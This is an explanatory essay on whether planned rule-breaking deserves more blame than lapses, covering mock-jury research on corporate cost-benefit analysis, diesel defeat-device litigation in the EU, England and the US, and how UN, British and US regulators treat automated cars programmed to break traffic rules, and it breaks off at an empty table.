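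In *When Does a Defendant's Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?*, Critcher and Inbar (2013) use the example of Kara, who finds a wallet full of cash in a car park, to explain the finding to trial lawyers. If she pockets it at once, she seems to have had no qualms to overcome. They distinguish this kind of quick decision from acting on a surge of emotion, which tends to reduce blame.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that people condemn planning, because people seem to use speed to judge how much the harm troubled the person. Someone who stands over a wallet for ten minutes is probably torn, but a design team can spend a year on the engineering of a feature without anyone having doubts about it. The length of a project therefore reveals little about how troubled the team was, unless someone wrote down an objection.

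### One patient or many, one manager or a machine

A policy also covers more cases than a lapse does. In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky asked doctors about a medical problem in either one patient or a group of similar patients. Doctors considering one patient gave more weight to that person's own concerns, and less to general effectiveness, than doctors considering a group did. In another scenario, students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment that was beneficial on average for one woman with a blood condition than for many women like her.

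Each woman's prospects were the same in both versions, so a student who approved the treatment for one but not for all would be inconsistent. Someone who excuses one rolling stop but condemns rolling stops by a whole fleet may be inconsistent in the same way. The result can't show which answer is right, and it may not be reliable, because Michael DeKay and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2000. Redelmeier and Tversky also asked people what they would recommend, not whom they would blame.

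Experiments on discrimination come closer to comparing a coded rule with an individual's conduct. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated against women than when a person had, apparently because they didn't think a machine could be prejudiced. This is evidence that reach alone doesn't make people angrier, since software that marks women down does so for every applicant, while a prejudiced manager affects only the applicants he sees. One study used more than 150 technology workers in Norway, and those who said they knew more about artificial intelligence were still less outraged. People were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

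Participants in Bigman and colleagues' study weren't told that the companies had decided to discriminate. Outrage rose when the researchers described the algorithm as the work of male programmers at a company known for sexism, apparently because people looked for a motive behind the code. Someone deliberately wrote the seven conditions for Tesla's rolling stop, so the finding gives little reason to expect that people would treat the rolling stop as a machine's mistake.

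Even the basic result is in some doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups of researchers.

A direct test of policies against lapses would keep the number of rolling stops and injuries the same and vary only whether a thousand drivers each chose to roll through or one programmer chose for them all. None of these experiments did that. They give fairly good evidence that people dislike it when someone trades lives for money, and that people look for the decision-maker's motives and doubts. We can still only guess how much planning a breach adds to blame by itself.

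### Are the mock jurors wrong?

Viscusi thinks people are mistaken to judge deliberate trade-offs more harshly. Under the usual economic test of negligence, a company must take a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, so a company that skips a more expensive one isn't even careless, let alone reckless. Feigenson describes another experiment, in which people read about an airline that had left a defect unrepaired because the repair would have cost more than the accidents it was likely to prevent. Of these readers, 84 per cent still wanted to award punitive damages.

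Viscusi thinks hindsight is part of the trouble. By the time of the trial, jurors see a dead person and a $400 part, and forget the many cars in which the part would have made no difference. He quotes the federal judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that an injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability".

In *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun replied that hindsight bias doesn't explain the experiment. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know something happened, to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. But all of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident, whichever version they read, and MacCoun pointed out there was no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more probable. He suggested that the results might instead reflect a clash between risk analysis and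 ordinary ideas of blame.

MacCoun also doubted that judges would do better than jurors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than his jurors. MacCoun noted that such studies compare judges with individual jurors, although groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

In "Moral Heuristics" (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein instead attributed the mistake to the rules of thumb people use to make moral judgements, which usually work but sometimes misfire. One such rule is not to knowingly cause a death. He imagined Company A, which knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and Company B, which knows that its product gives each of its ten million customers a one in a million chance of dying. Either company could remove the danger for $100 million.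 Sunstein suspected that people would punish Company A more severely, though the two companies are doing the same thing.

This fits Viscusi's results well. An analysis turns a vague risk into a number of deaths, which makes a company look like Company A. The rule of thumb works well in private life, where someone who knows that his act will kill a person nearly always has a terrible reason or none. It is less reliable for a manufacturer that learns of the deaths by multiplying the risk from each product by the number sold.

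But consistency doesn't tell us how harshly to treat the two companies. Sunstein would treat Company A more like Company B. Heinzerling, who thinks polluters kill knowingly even when nobody can name the victims, could accept that the companies are alike and say that people have been too easy on Company B. To show that the harsher judgement is the mistaken one, Sunstein needs a separate argument that the deaths were worth accepting at that price.

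### The same analysis at two prices

That argument depends heavily on the number used in the analysis. For example, the redesign in Viscusi's carmaker case still costs $40 million and saves ten lives.

| Value put on each life | Value of ten lives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $8 million | Leave the design alone |
| $3 million | $30 million | Leave the design alone |
| $7 million | $70 million | Make the change |

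The decision changes at a value of $4 million per life. Viscusi would say that the company with the low figure used a sound method, and that the remedy is to raise the figure. Court awards mainly replace the income a family has lost, which is roughly a tenth of the value of avoiding death implied by people's own choices. He makes the same point about the Ivey memo at General Motors. At $7 million a life instead of Ivey's $200,000, preventing fuel-fed fires was worth $77 per new car, far more than the $8.59 that the plaintiffs said a safer tank would have cost.

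Someone on the jurors' side can answer that the $800,000 was an estimate of what a death would cost the company, not of what a life is worth. A firm that compares this figure with the price of a repair is working out whether it is cheaper to fix the car or pay the families, and the document shows that it gave no weight to anything the victims would lose beyond what it would have to pay. Plaintiffs' lawyers made this accusation against Chrysler over a minivan door latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle to improve. On this view, the document is evidence of indifference, and a juror who punishes the company more after reading it has learned something relevant.

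This is persuasive for the low figure, but the mock jurors gave the harshest punishment to the company that used $3 million. That company had taken its figure from the regulator, so its choice does not suggest indifference.

Even so, the people who blamed this company may have been right that it should have redesigned the car. Viscusi himself puts the value of a statistical life at about $7 million in 2000 dollars, based on research available at the time of the *Anderson* trial. By that standard, the redesign was worth the money and the government's figure was too low. That doesn't mean the company deserved punitive damages, since relying on the government's figure in good faith looks like an honest mistake, for which compensation is normally enough.

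It may also matter whose risk the company was pricing. The value of a statistical life comes from people who accept a danger to themselves in return for something. A car buyer roughly does this, since he saves $400, although he hardly agreed to the risk if nobody told him about the wiring. A pedestrian at an all-way stop gains nothing when a car rolls through. Viscusi partly agrees, arguing that informed customers lead companies to an efficient level of safety when they bear the risk themselves, but that other dangers, such as pollution, call for regulation.

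People also react more strongly to losing safety than to going without more of it. In a survey Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 for a bottle of insecticide that lowered the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When the new version instead raised the risk by only 1 in 10,000, 77 per cent refused to buy it, and the others wanted $2.86 off. Viscusi isn't sure whether this is irrational. People may exaggerate new dangers, or losing a protection they had may be a real harm in itself. A carmaker could raise the expected number of deaths by the same amount whether it declined to add a shield or removed a full stop at junctions, but removing the stop would take away a protection pedestrians already had.

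Feigenson objects more broadly that the researchers judged jurors by how well their awards would deter wrongdoing, and left out retribution, the aim of punishing a wrong because it deserves punishment. The participants seem to care about retribution. Vidmar describes a survey in which large majorities of law students at the University of Chicago, a centre of economic thinking about law, rejected a ruling based purely on deterrence. In another experiment, people read that only 1 in 100 victims received compensation. Under deterrence theory, awards should be much larger in that case to make up for the 99 who got nothing, but participants didn't raise them.

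Calandrillo (2012) applies that theory in full, arguing that courts should impose punitive damages whenever a defendant has escaped paying for earlier harm, even if it did nothing outrageous. He adds that punishing behaviour merely for being offensive can be harmful. If one victim in four wins compensation, that victim's award should be about four times the loss, and whether the company wrote a memo would hardly matter.

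Few people would accept a system that charged a careless firm and a callous one the same amount. But retribution alone doesn't justify the mock jurors' decisions, because anyone who wants to punish a wrong has to identify it. Caring too little about other people's lives is wrong. Doing a calculation isn't wrong in itself, and it may or may not be evidence that a firm cared too little.

### Will companies stop doing the sums?

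Even if the jurors' reaction is fair, it may discourage companies from analyzing safety risks. Suppose all ten families sue Viscusi's carmaker, and each receives $800,000 in compensation plus the median punitive award from the experiment. The company pays $18 million if it did no analysis and $108 million if it did one using NHTSA's figure. The redesign would have cost $40 million. A company that cared only about money and expected awards like these would keep the design and avoid estimating how many people it would kill.

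The same would be true of a coded exception. Anyone worried about pedestrians should want the programmers to estimate how many pedestrians the cars will hit if they are allowed to make rolling stops. But a company that expects a jury to read the estimate has a reason not to ask for one.

Viscusi thinks something like this happened at General Motors. In 2014 the company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it said had caused thirteen deaths. By the following January, the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted fifty death claims. GM had discouraged staff from using words such as "defect", and managers were known for the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed on action that nobody intended to take. Viscusi found no economic analysis of the switch in the 315-page report that GM commissioned. A simple one would have supported a recall. At $9.1 million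 a life, the government's figure in 2013, thirteen deaths came to $118 million, while the recall cost about $100 million.

He suggests that GM had learned from earlier verdicts, though he admits that nobody has established the link. A more ordinary explanation is that carmakers have to report safety defects to the government, so managers who don't want to report one have a reason to avoid the word "defect", whatever juries think of cost-benefit analysis.

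Punitive awards against manufacturers are also uncommon. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998. Only about 7 per cent were in product-liability cases, which is fewer than two a year in a large state. A company's lawyers may still worry more about one enormous verdict than about the average. The jury in the Chrysler case awarded $250 million in punitive damages, and the award had already made headlines by the time an appeals court threw it out.

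To remove the incentive, Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for companies that analyse safety features using federal agencies' procedures and the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the analysis found that a feature cost more than it was worth, the company could show the analysis to the jury in its defence, but the plaintiff could not introduce it. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the company would lose this protection.

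This would stop companies from using $800,000 a life, but they would still supply the other numbers. At $9.1 million a life, the carmaker's redesign is worth $91 million if it saves ten people. If the company's engineers predict only four deaths, the redesign is worth $36.4 million, which is less than it costs. The company then keeps its protection, and the plaintiff can't show the jury the document that contains the low forecast. Viscusi suggests a stronger version in which companies file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which could review and approve them. That would help if the department had staff who could check the forecasts.

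The proposal also suits design choices better than decisions to break a rule. No rule required Viscusi's carmaker to use the safer wiring, so somebody had to decide whether it was worth $400. But lawmakers have already decided that cars must stop at stop signs, and using the right value of life wouldn't give a company the authority to overrule them.

Courts could also reduce the incentive to avoid analysis by treating a company that should have done an analysis, and didn't, as severely as one that did it and ignored the danger. In the example with ten families, the carmaker would then save nothing by staying ignorant. Jurors would have to decide what a careful company would have investigated, which is harder than reading a memo, but they already make similar judgements in negligence cases.

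All of this assumes that companies respond to punitive damages, and Viscusi has argued elsewhere that the awards don't make companies safer. He compared toxic chemical accidents and other measures in four states that don't allow such awards with those in the rest, and found no sign of deterrence. The philosopher and law professor David Luban wrote a rebuttal, and told Multinational Monitor (1999) that he had found "13 critical errors" in the argument. The comparison would be a poor test for cars in any case, because a manufacturer sells the same model in every state.

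Viscusi's two claims are in some tension, since the same awards would have to be too weak to make products safer but strong enough to stop companies from studying safety. Both could be true if changing its records costs a company less than changing its products. In that case, juries would do better to base the punishment on the danger the company left in place, and to use its documents only as evidence of what it knew and why it went ahead.

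## How have courts treated exceptions written into emission-control software?

Courts can examine a carmaker's decision directly in its emission-control software, because engineers have to specify the conditions in which a car will clean its exhaust less thoroughly. Jurors who want to know why a company accepted a danger usually have to rely on memos and testimony, which courts can also use in software cases. Judges have more experience with coded exceptions in diesel cars than in any other product. Some carmakers wrote software simply to cheat, but the harder cases concern exceptions that lawmakers deliberately allowed.

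### How a car recognises a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which are gases that harm health and help form smog. Most of the disputed software controls exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. Because this gas contains little oxygen, the fuel burns at a lower temperature and less NOx forms. But recirculation tends to increase fuel use and produce more soot, which can clog the valve that lets the exhaust back in.

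European regulators used to measure cars' NOx emissions only in a laboratory. According to Cockerill (2026) in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, an English judgment on diesel emissions, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers for 1,180 seconds (just under 20 minutes) in a room at 20 to 30°C. Because every car followed the same pattern, a program could recognise the test.

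A defeat device is a part or program that makes a car's emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Volkswagen's engine computer compared the car's movement with the pattern of the emissions test, and the car recirculated plenty of exhaust as long as the two matched. When the driver departed from the pattern, usually within seconds, the computer switched to a mode that recirculated less exhaust and released far more NOx, and in which the car would have failed the test. Another manufacturer reportedly used a timer that cut recirculation after 22 minutes, just after the test would have finished.

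Most exceptions written into software suspend a rule in special circumstances. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, followed the emissions rule only when they were being tested, much as the New Jersey factory lowered its safety guard into place for inspectors.

### Volkswagen

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx in normal driving. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair American cars and reduce pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes in the United States, paying $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. AllMind's *'Dieselgate': Five carmakers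 go on trial over emissions cheat claims* puts Volkswagen's worldwide liabilities at over €32 billion and its settlement with British owners at £193 million.

In May 2025, after a trial lasting nearly four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel engine development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two, one of whom had led development for the whole Volkswagen brand, received suspended sentences.

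Volkswagen defended the software in England's High Court in *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors* (2020). It argued that the court should look at all pollutants together, so that an increase in NOx might not matter if other emissions fell. The judge replied that too much of any one pollutant is undesirable in itself. He also rejected the argument that he should compare only the car's emissions on the road with and without the software, because the proper comparison was between the car's performance in the test and on the road.

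Volkswagen planned its violation and also lied, so the size of the penalties doesn't show how much worse it is to plan a violation. The Braunschweig convictions were for deceiving people, and one of the American crimes was obstruction of justice. To separate the planning from the deception, we need cases in which a carmaker could at least argue that its exception was legal.

### Exceptions that a regulator can check

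American rules treat a defeat device as a type of auxiliary emission control device, which is any element of a car's design, including software, that senses something such as temperature or speed to change how the emission controls work. An auxiliary device counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving, unless the official test substantially covers the circumstances in which it operates, the manufacturer needs it to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, or it does no more than starting the engine requires.

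A manufacturer must list its auxiliary devices when it applies for a certificate to sell a model, and must justify any that weaken the emission controls. Hiding a device can therefore break the law even if the device would have qualified for an exception. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary devices in about 104,000 Jeeps and Ram pickup trucks. The agency was still investigating whether they were defeat devices. Two years later the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $305 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

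European lawmakers copied the American definition of a defeat device almost word for word in 1998, but they didn't require a comparable list until after the Volkswagen scandal. Since May 2016, according to Cockerill, manufacturers have had to describe each "auxiliary emission strategy", including what triggers it, to the authority that approves their cars.

Disclosing an exception gives the regulator a chance to object before millions of cars are on the road. But the regulator has to understand what it reads, and the company knows its engine much better than the regulator does. European courts later had to decide what happens when a regulator approves an exception it should have refused.

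### The thermal window

Article 5(2) of EU Regulation 715/2007 bans defeat devices but allows three exceptions similar to the American ones. The most disputed exception covers a device needed to protect the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle". Many carmakers relied on this exception to defend thermal windows, programs that recirculate the full amount of exhaust only within a certain temperature range.

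There is an engineering reason for such programs. In very cold air, recirculated exhaust can make the fuel burn unsteadily, and deposits can jam the valve. Renault told the English court that faults in the recirculation systems of its older diesels had averaged about 6,000 a month between 2003 and 2007. One of its cars caught fire because of a clogged soot filter while following the 2007 Tour de France. Cockerill thought the fire was a weak example, but had no doubt that the problems were real and had influenced Renault's later designs.

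The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted the exception in December 2020, in case C-693/18. French prosecutors were investigating an unnamed carmaker, almost certainly Volkswagen, whose cars detected the approval test. An expert had found that if the valve had worked on the road as it did in the test, the cars would have produced about half as much NOx, but about 5 per cent more of some other emissions. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains that the judges held that software which improves emission control during the test is a defeat device, even if the same improvement occasionally occurs in normal driving. They also held that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up could not justify a defeat device, because "damage" and "accident" meant sudden events and a manufacturer can foresee that an engine will get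 dirty.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the thermal window in July 2022, in three Austrian cases, C-128/20, C-134/20 and C-145/20. Agence Europe's *‘Dieselgate’, Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen’s software update illegal* reports that Volkswagen had installed the window in the update that was supposed to make its cars legal. According to the Austrian courts, the cars fully recirculated exhaust only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Outside those limits, recirculation fell steadily to zero. The window included the temperatures used in laboratory tests, but much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year.

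The judges ruled that the software was a defeat device. Such a device could be excused only if it prevented an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to endanger people while the car was moving, and if no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved the car. Even a device that met these conditions was illegal if it had to operate for most of the year in normal driving, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022) states in its headline, because otherwise the exception would apply more often than the ban.

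This last condition makes more sense if the ruling is read as a rule for designers. A company that finds its emission controls unsafe in ordinary weather can still change the hardware or choose a different technology before selling the car. The condition may otherwise look arbitrary, because if cold weather really made recirculation dangerous on 250 days a year, drivers would need protection on every one of them.

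Volkswagen claimed that the ruling had confirmed its position. In Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022), the company said that the window in the models concerned began at 10°C, not 15°C, and that its thermal windows remained permissible. Later that year, however, the same court held that even a 15 per cent cut in recirculation could count as a defeat device, and that high research costs, expensive parts or more frequent servicing could not justify one. EU lawmakers had already considered the industry's costs when they set the emission limits.

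Carmakers also widened some of the windows later, which cast doubt on how necessary the original limits had been. The owners' lawyers in the English case listed these changes. Some Peugeot and Citroën cars originally began to reduce recirculation when the air was colder than about 17 to 19°C. One update lowered that point to 7 to 9°C, and another to around freezing. The lawyers argued that carmakers had widened their windows without changing the durability figures they gave regulators, which suggested that the extra wear was slight. Engineers may have learned more about their engines in the meantime, but that would not explain why so many of the early windows began close to the test temperatures.

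Official approval did not make these devices lawful. Germany's motor transport authority had approved the Volkswagen update, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In a 2025 case, the EU court held that a carmaker could not avoid compensating buyers by arguing that official approval had led it into an unavoidable mistake. That is reasonable for compensation, since buyers did not choose the software, but a company that fully explained its exception and received permission deserves much less punishment than one that hid the software.

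### An English judge takes a narrower view

About 1.6 million owners sued carmakers in England over their diesel cars. The trial of the legal issues concerned 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, and the judge, Sara Cockerill, ruled on 10 July 2026. She upheld two of 38 allegations, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*.

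Both sides had taken extreme positions. Under the owners' interpretation, a program that reduced exhaust gas recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two at -10°C would be illegal, and so would nearly every diesel car of the period. Some manufacturers argued for interpretations that would have allowed almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

According to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's summary of its ruling, the judge held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test or its boundaries, and that its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test than on the road. It was not enough for owners to prove that the controls worked less well outside the test. She treated the 2020 EU judgment as binding on the points it had decided, because it came just before the end of the Brexit transition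 period. She was free to depart from the 2022 judgments because they came after that period.

The judge's definition of a defeat device depends more on a program's purpose than on how much it pollutes. One of the two strategies she ruled against, in a Mercedes, allegedly kept the engine coolant artificially cool in test conditions, with a timer set to last just long enough for the test. Yet when engineers switched it off and repeated the test, NOx emissions barely changed. Other programs may have released much more NOx on the road but were legal because they were not designed to detect the test. Under a broader definition, she would have found defeat devices in cars from all five manufacturers.

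The narrow definition, which covers only software that looks for an emissions test, fits well with the regulation's numerical limits on NOx. Both sides agreed that those limits applied only in the laboratory, so a car that exceeded them on the road was not breaking them. But the definition is harder to reconcile with the exceptions. Software that looks for a test will rarely be needed to protect an engine, so lawmakers who meant to ban only such software had little reason to write an exception for engine protection. The EU court's broader definition gives that exception a purpose, but it also makes the legality of many ordinary engineering choices depend on the exception.

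The owners' lawyers had warned that a relaxed approach would turn Great Britain into a "defeat device Brexit Island". Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) announced that they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. Mercedes and Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot-Citroën, were also considering appeals, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has since argued in court that its customers lost nothing.

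### One badly maintained car

A neglected diesel can pollute for years too if, for example, soot jams its recirculation valve shut. In Britain, a car more than three years old must pass an annual inspection, and if it fails, the owner has to get it repaired, whether he forgot about the fault or decided to live with it. The inspection measures smoke from diesels, not NOx, so a jammed valve may go unnoticed unless a warning light comes on. Some American states let an owner who has spent a set amount on repairs keep driving a car that has failed its emissions test, at least for a while.

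Regulators also expect emission controls to wear. When European authorities approve a model, they adjust its test results for the gradual decline of these controls over 160,000 km. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA can order a recall if a substantial number of cars break the standards "although properly maintained and used". One owner's neglect is therefore not evidence against the manufacturer. Owners routinely have clogged parts repaired, but the EU court refused to accept clogging as a reason for a defeat device.

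Under the Clean Air Act as amended in 1990, an owner who knowingly removes or disables his car's emission controls faces a penalty of up to $2,500, while a manufacturer or dealer who does the same faces up to $25,000. Both figures have since risen with inflation. The penalty is probably higher for manufacturers because regulators and buyers rely on their assurance that the car meets the standards, whereas an owner who tampers with his own car has usually given nobody such an assurance. The size of a manufacturer's fleet can't explain the difference, since the penalties apply to each car separately.

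## What do road regulators allow when a car is programmed to break traffic rules?

European lawmakers wrote exceptions into their ban on defeat devices, and carmakers have spent years in court over how wide those exceptions are. Regulators of automated cars have so far simply told manufacturers that their cars must obey traffic law, with little detail about when, if ever, the software may break it.

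Cars break traffic rules for different reasons. A car may run a red light because its cameras misread the signal, which is a malfunction. It may exceed the speed limit because its owner picked a fast driving mode that the maker offers, which makes the breach a chosen setting. Or it may keep stopping where stopping is banned, while the company pays the tickets and changes nothing. The company may never have ordered the breach, but it knows about it and tolerates it.

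An agency that cares only about danger could treat planned violations and mistakes alike, but one that thinks a planned violation is worse would have to find out why the car broke the rule.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, approved two instruments on automated driving systems. These systems are hardware and software that do all the driving without human supervision. The instruments therefore cover robotaxis but not the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to owners, who have to supervise it. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) describes them as the first internationally harmonised framework for such systems.

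Neither instrument binds carmakers directly yet. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country may adopt into its own law. A country that finds it can't do so is expected to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't adopt the text as regulation. UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for countries that approve each car model before it goes on sale. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gave those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

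Manufacturers will have to demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules" in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads, UN News (2026) reported. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) lists obeying traffic laws among the basic requirements for an automated driving system, along with avoiding collisions and managing the handover between car and human.

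Traffic rules are national. UNECE's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping required a car to follow the rules of the country it was driving in. In September 2025, Chinese researchers proposed the same principle and added that automated cars should follow the same rules as human drivers. Their presentation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025), reported that automated cars under test obeyed traffic rules inconsistently, and the researchers had drawn up 398 criteria for checking compliance. On this principle, software may use any exception that the law gives a human driver, so an automated car breaks no rule by crossing the centre line to pass an obstruction in a country that lets human drivers do so.

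A manufacturer that wanted to add its own exception would have a harder time, though it would have some room to argue because the instruments set no numerical performance limits. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in March that the instruments rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management system, its monitoring of cars already on the road, and its safety case, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk. A company could try to show in its safety case that rolling through an empty junction at 5 mph creates no unreasonable risk. The authority could accept all the company's figures and still reply that obeying traffic law is a separate duty.

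Some of the duties also conflict. An automated car must obey the law and must not unreasonably disrupt traffic, but it may do the latter if it waits behind a broken-down lorry because of a solid line. Britain proposed guidance on disruption in April 2026, explaining that a car may make others adjust their speed when it joins a motorway, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These manoeuvres are all lawful, so the examples don't resolve the lorry case. Another British proposal covers police and other road-safety officers, whose instructions a car must have some way of following. An officer can order a car to move out of the way or avoid a particular road, in which case someone with public authority has made the exception on the spot.

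The guidance comes closest to distinguishing a policy from a lapse in its rules on reporting. Manufacturers must tell the authorities when their cars fail to drive as required, and a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would include "systematic or repeated deviations" among the failures they must report. It adds that some failures are so serious that a single report can reveal an unreasonable risk.

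A coded exception is systematic, since the car departs from the rule whenever the conditions are met, but so are most software faults. A person who runs the same red light every morning has probably decided to, whereas a program with a fault at that junction will run it just as regularly without anyone having chosen that. Repetition, which is good evidence of a policy in people, is therefore poor evidence of one in software. The proposed wording would cover both the exception and the fault without distinguishing them. Under a further proposal, from the engineering body SAE, whether a problem is an unreasonable risk would depend on how often it happens and how severe it is, not on whether anyone intended it.

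Intention is even harder to identify in software that learns to drive from examples. In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to deciding what to do. Japan was concerned that investigators have limited insight into how such a model makes decisions and may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). When version 12 of Tesla's software rolled over the line at a stop sign, it was probably copying human drivers, and no engineer could have identified the instruction responsible. Governments expect to adopt the existing guidance in March 2027, and the group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

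### Safely and legally in Britain

In Britain, a car must pass the test in section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 before it can drive itself on public roads. The maker must have designed the car to travel autonomously, and the car must be capable of doing so "safely and legally".

Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Parliament therefore did not require perfect obedience, which no manufacturer could promise. An infraction is, broadly, anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a human driver did it.

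This wording suits malfunctions. If a car misreads one stop line in a million, its maker can say that the risk of an infraction is very low. A car programmed to roll through every empty junction would commit infractions all day, and it is hard to see how a minister could call that risk low. But a coded exception for something rare, such as a branch lying across half the road, might add so few infractions that the car would still pass. So the definition tends to exclude common exceptions but can allow rare ones, and it would treat equally frequent mistakes the same way.

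The transport secretary, who applies the test, must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the statement, which was open for consultation from 17 June to 9 September. The first of the draft's ten principles is that these cars should drive "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code". That principle mentions speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, and includes no exceptions.

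This first principle is stricter than the Act in one way. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, contains a lot of advice as well as law, and drivers commit no offence by ignoring the advice, but the draft says automated cars should follow both. The principle is also looser than the Act, because a minister only has to have regard to it, which means taking it seriously but still being free to decide that something else matters more.

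Other principles in the draft could give a car reason to break a rule. Under the third, a car should respond to hazards with "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm", and under the sixth, it should minimise risk to its occupants and everyone else. If a lorry is sliding towards a car waiting at a red light and the junction ahead is clear, the first principle requires the car to stay where it is, while the third and sixth favour moving forward. The draft does not rank the principles, so a manufacturer has to guess how the minister would resolve the conflict, or ask while applying for authorisation. The Law Commissions had earlier consulted the public on particular cases in which a car might break a rule.

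The draft sets the standard of driving at that of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than the average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was still too low for a machine, while manufacturers objected that nobody could define or measure anything higher. Many of those who described careful and competent driving mentioned obeying traffic laws. If good drivers are by definition law-abiding, the common argument that a car should be free to do what good drivers do can't justify rolling stops, even though most people make them.

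The tenth principle applies the same standard to evidence. When a company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should come from British drivers who are sober and attentive and "follow traffic rules". The principle does not mention training, but a company that compared its car with law-abiding drivers would probably be asked why it had trained the car on drivers who break the law. If full stops at stop signs are as rare as Tesla's data suggest, a company that excluded drivers who roll through would have very little stop-sign footage to train on.

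The government also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met one. Assessors will watch how the car behaves, which makes a coded exception easier to catch than an occasional fault. If the car rolls through a quiet junction during its assessment, every car with that software will do the same in those conditions, but an assessor will probably not see a fault that occurs once in a million junctions.

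Once cars are on the road, the company responsible for a model must make sure it continues to meet the test. The Act lets regulators order changes, impose fines and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The draft principles may guide regulators when they decide whether to investigate or punish. They contain no rule that a deliberate breach is worse than an accidental one, although a regulator setting a fine would have good reason to ask whether the breach was deliberate.

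### Red lights and wrong lanes

In the United States, the states set traffic law, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) polices vehicle defects. States have adapted their traffic codes to driverless cars in different ways. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the driver under traffic law and requires the car to be capable of obeying that law. Arguably, a car meets this requirement if it can stop at every stop sign, even if it is programmed not to.

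NHTSA's largest inquiry into cars that break traffic law concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving. On 7 October 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA had 58 incidents on file, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

| What the car did | Owners' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
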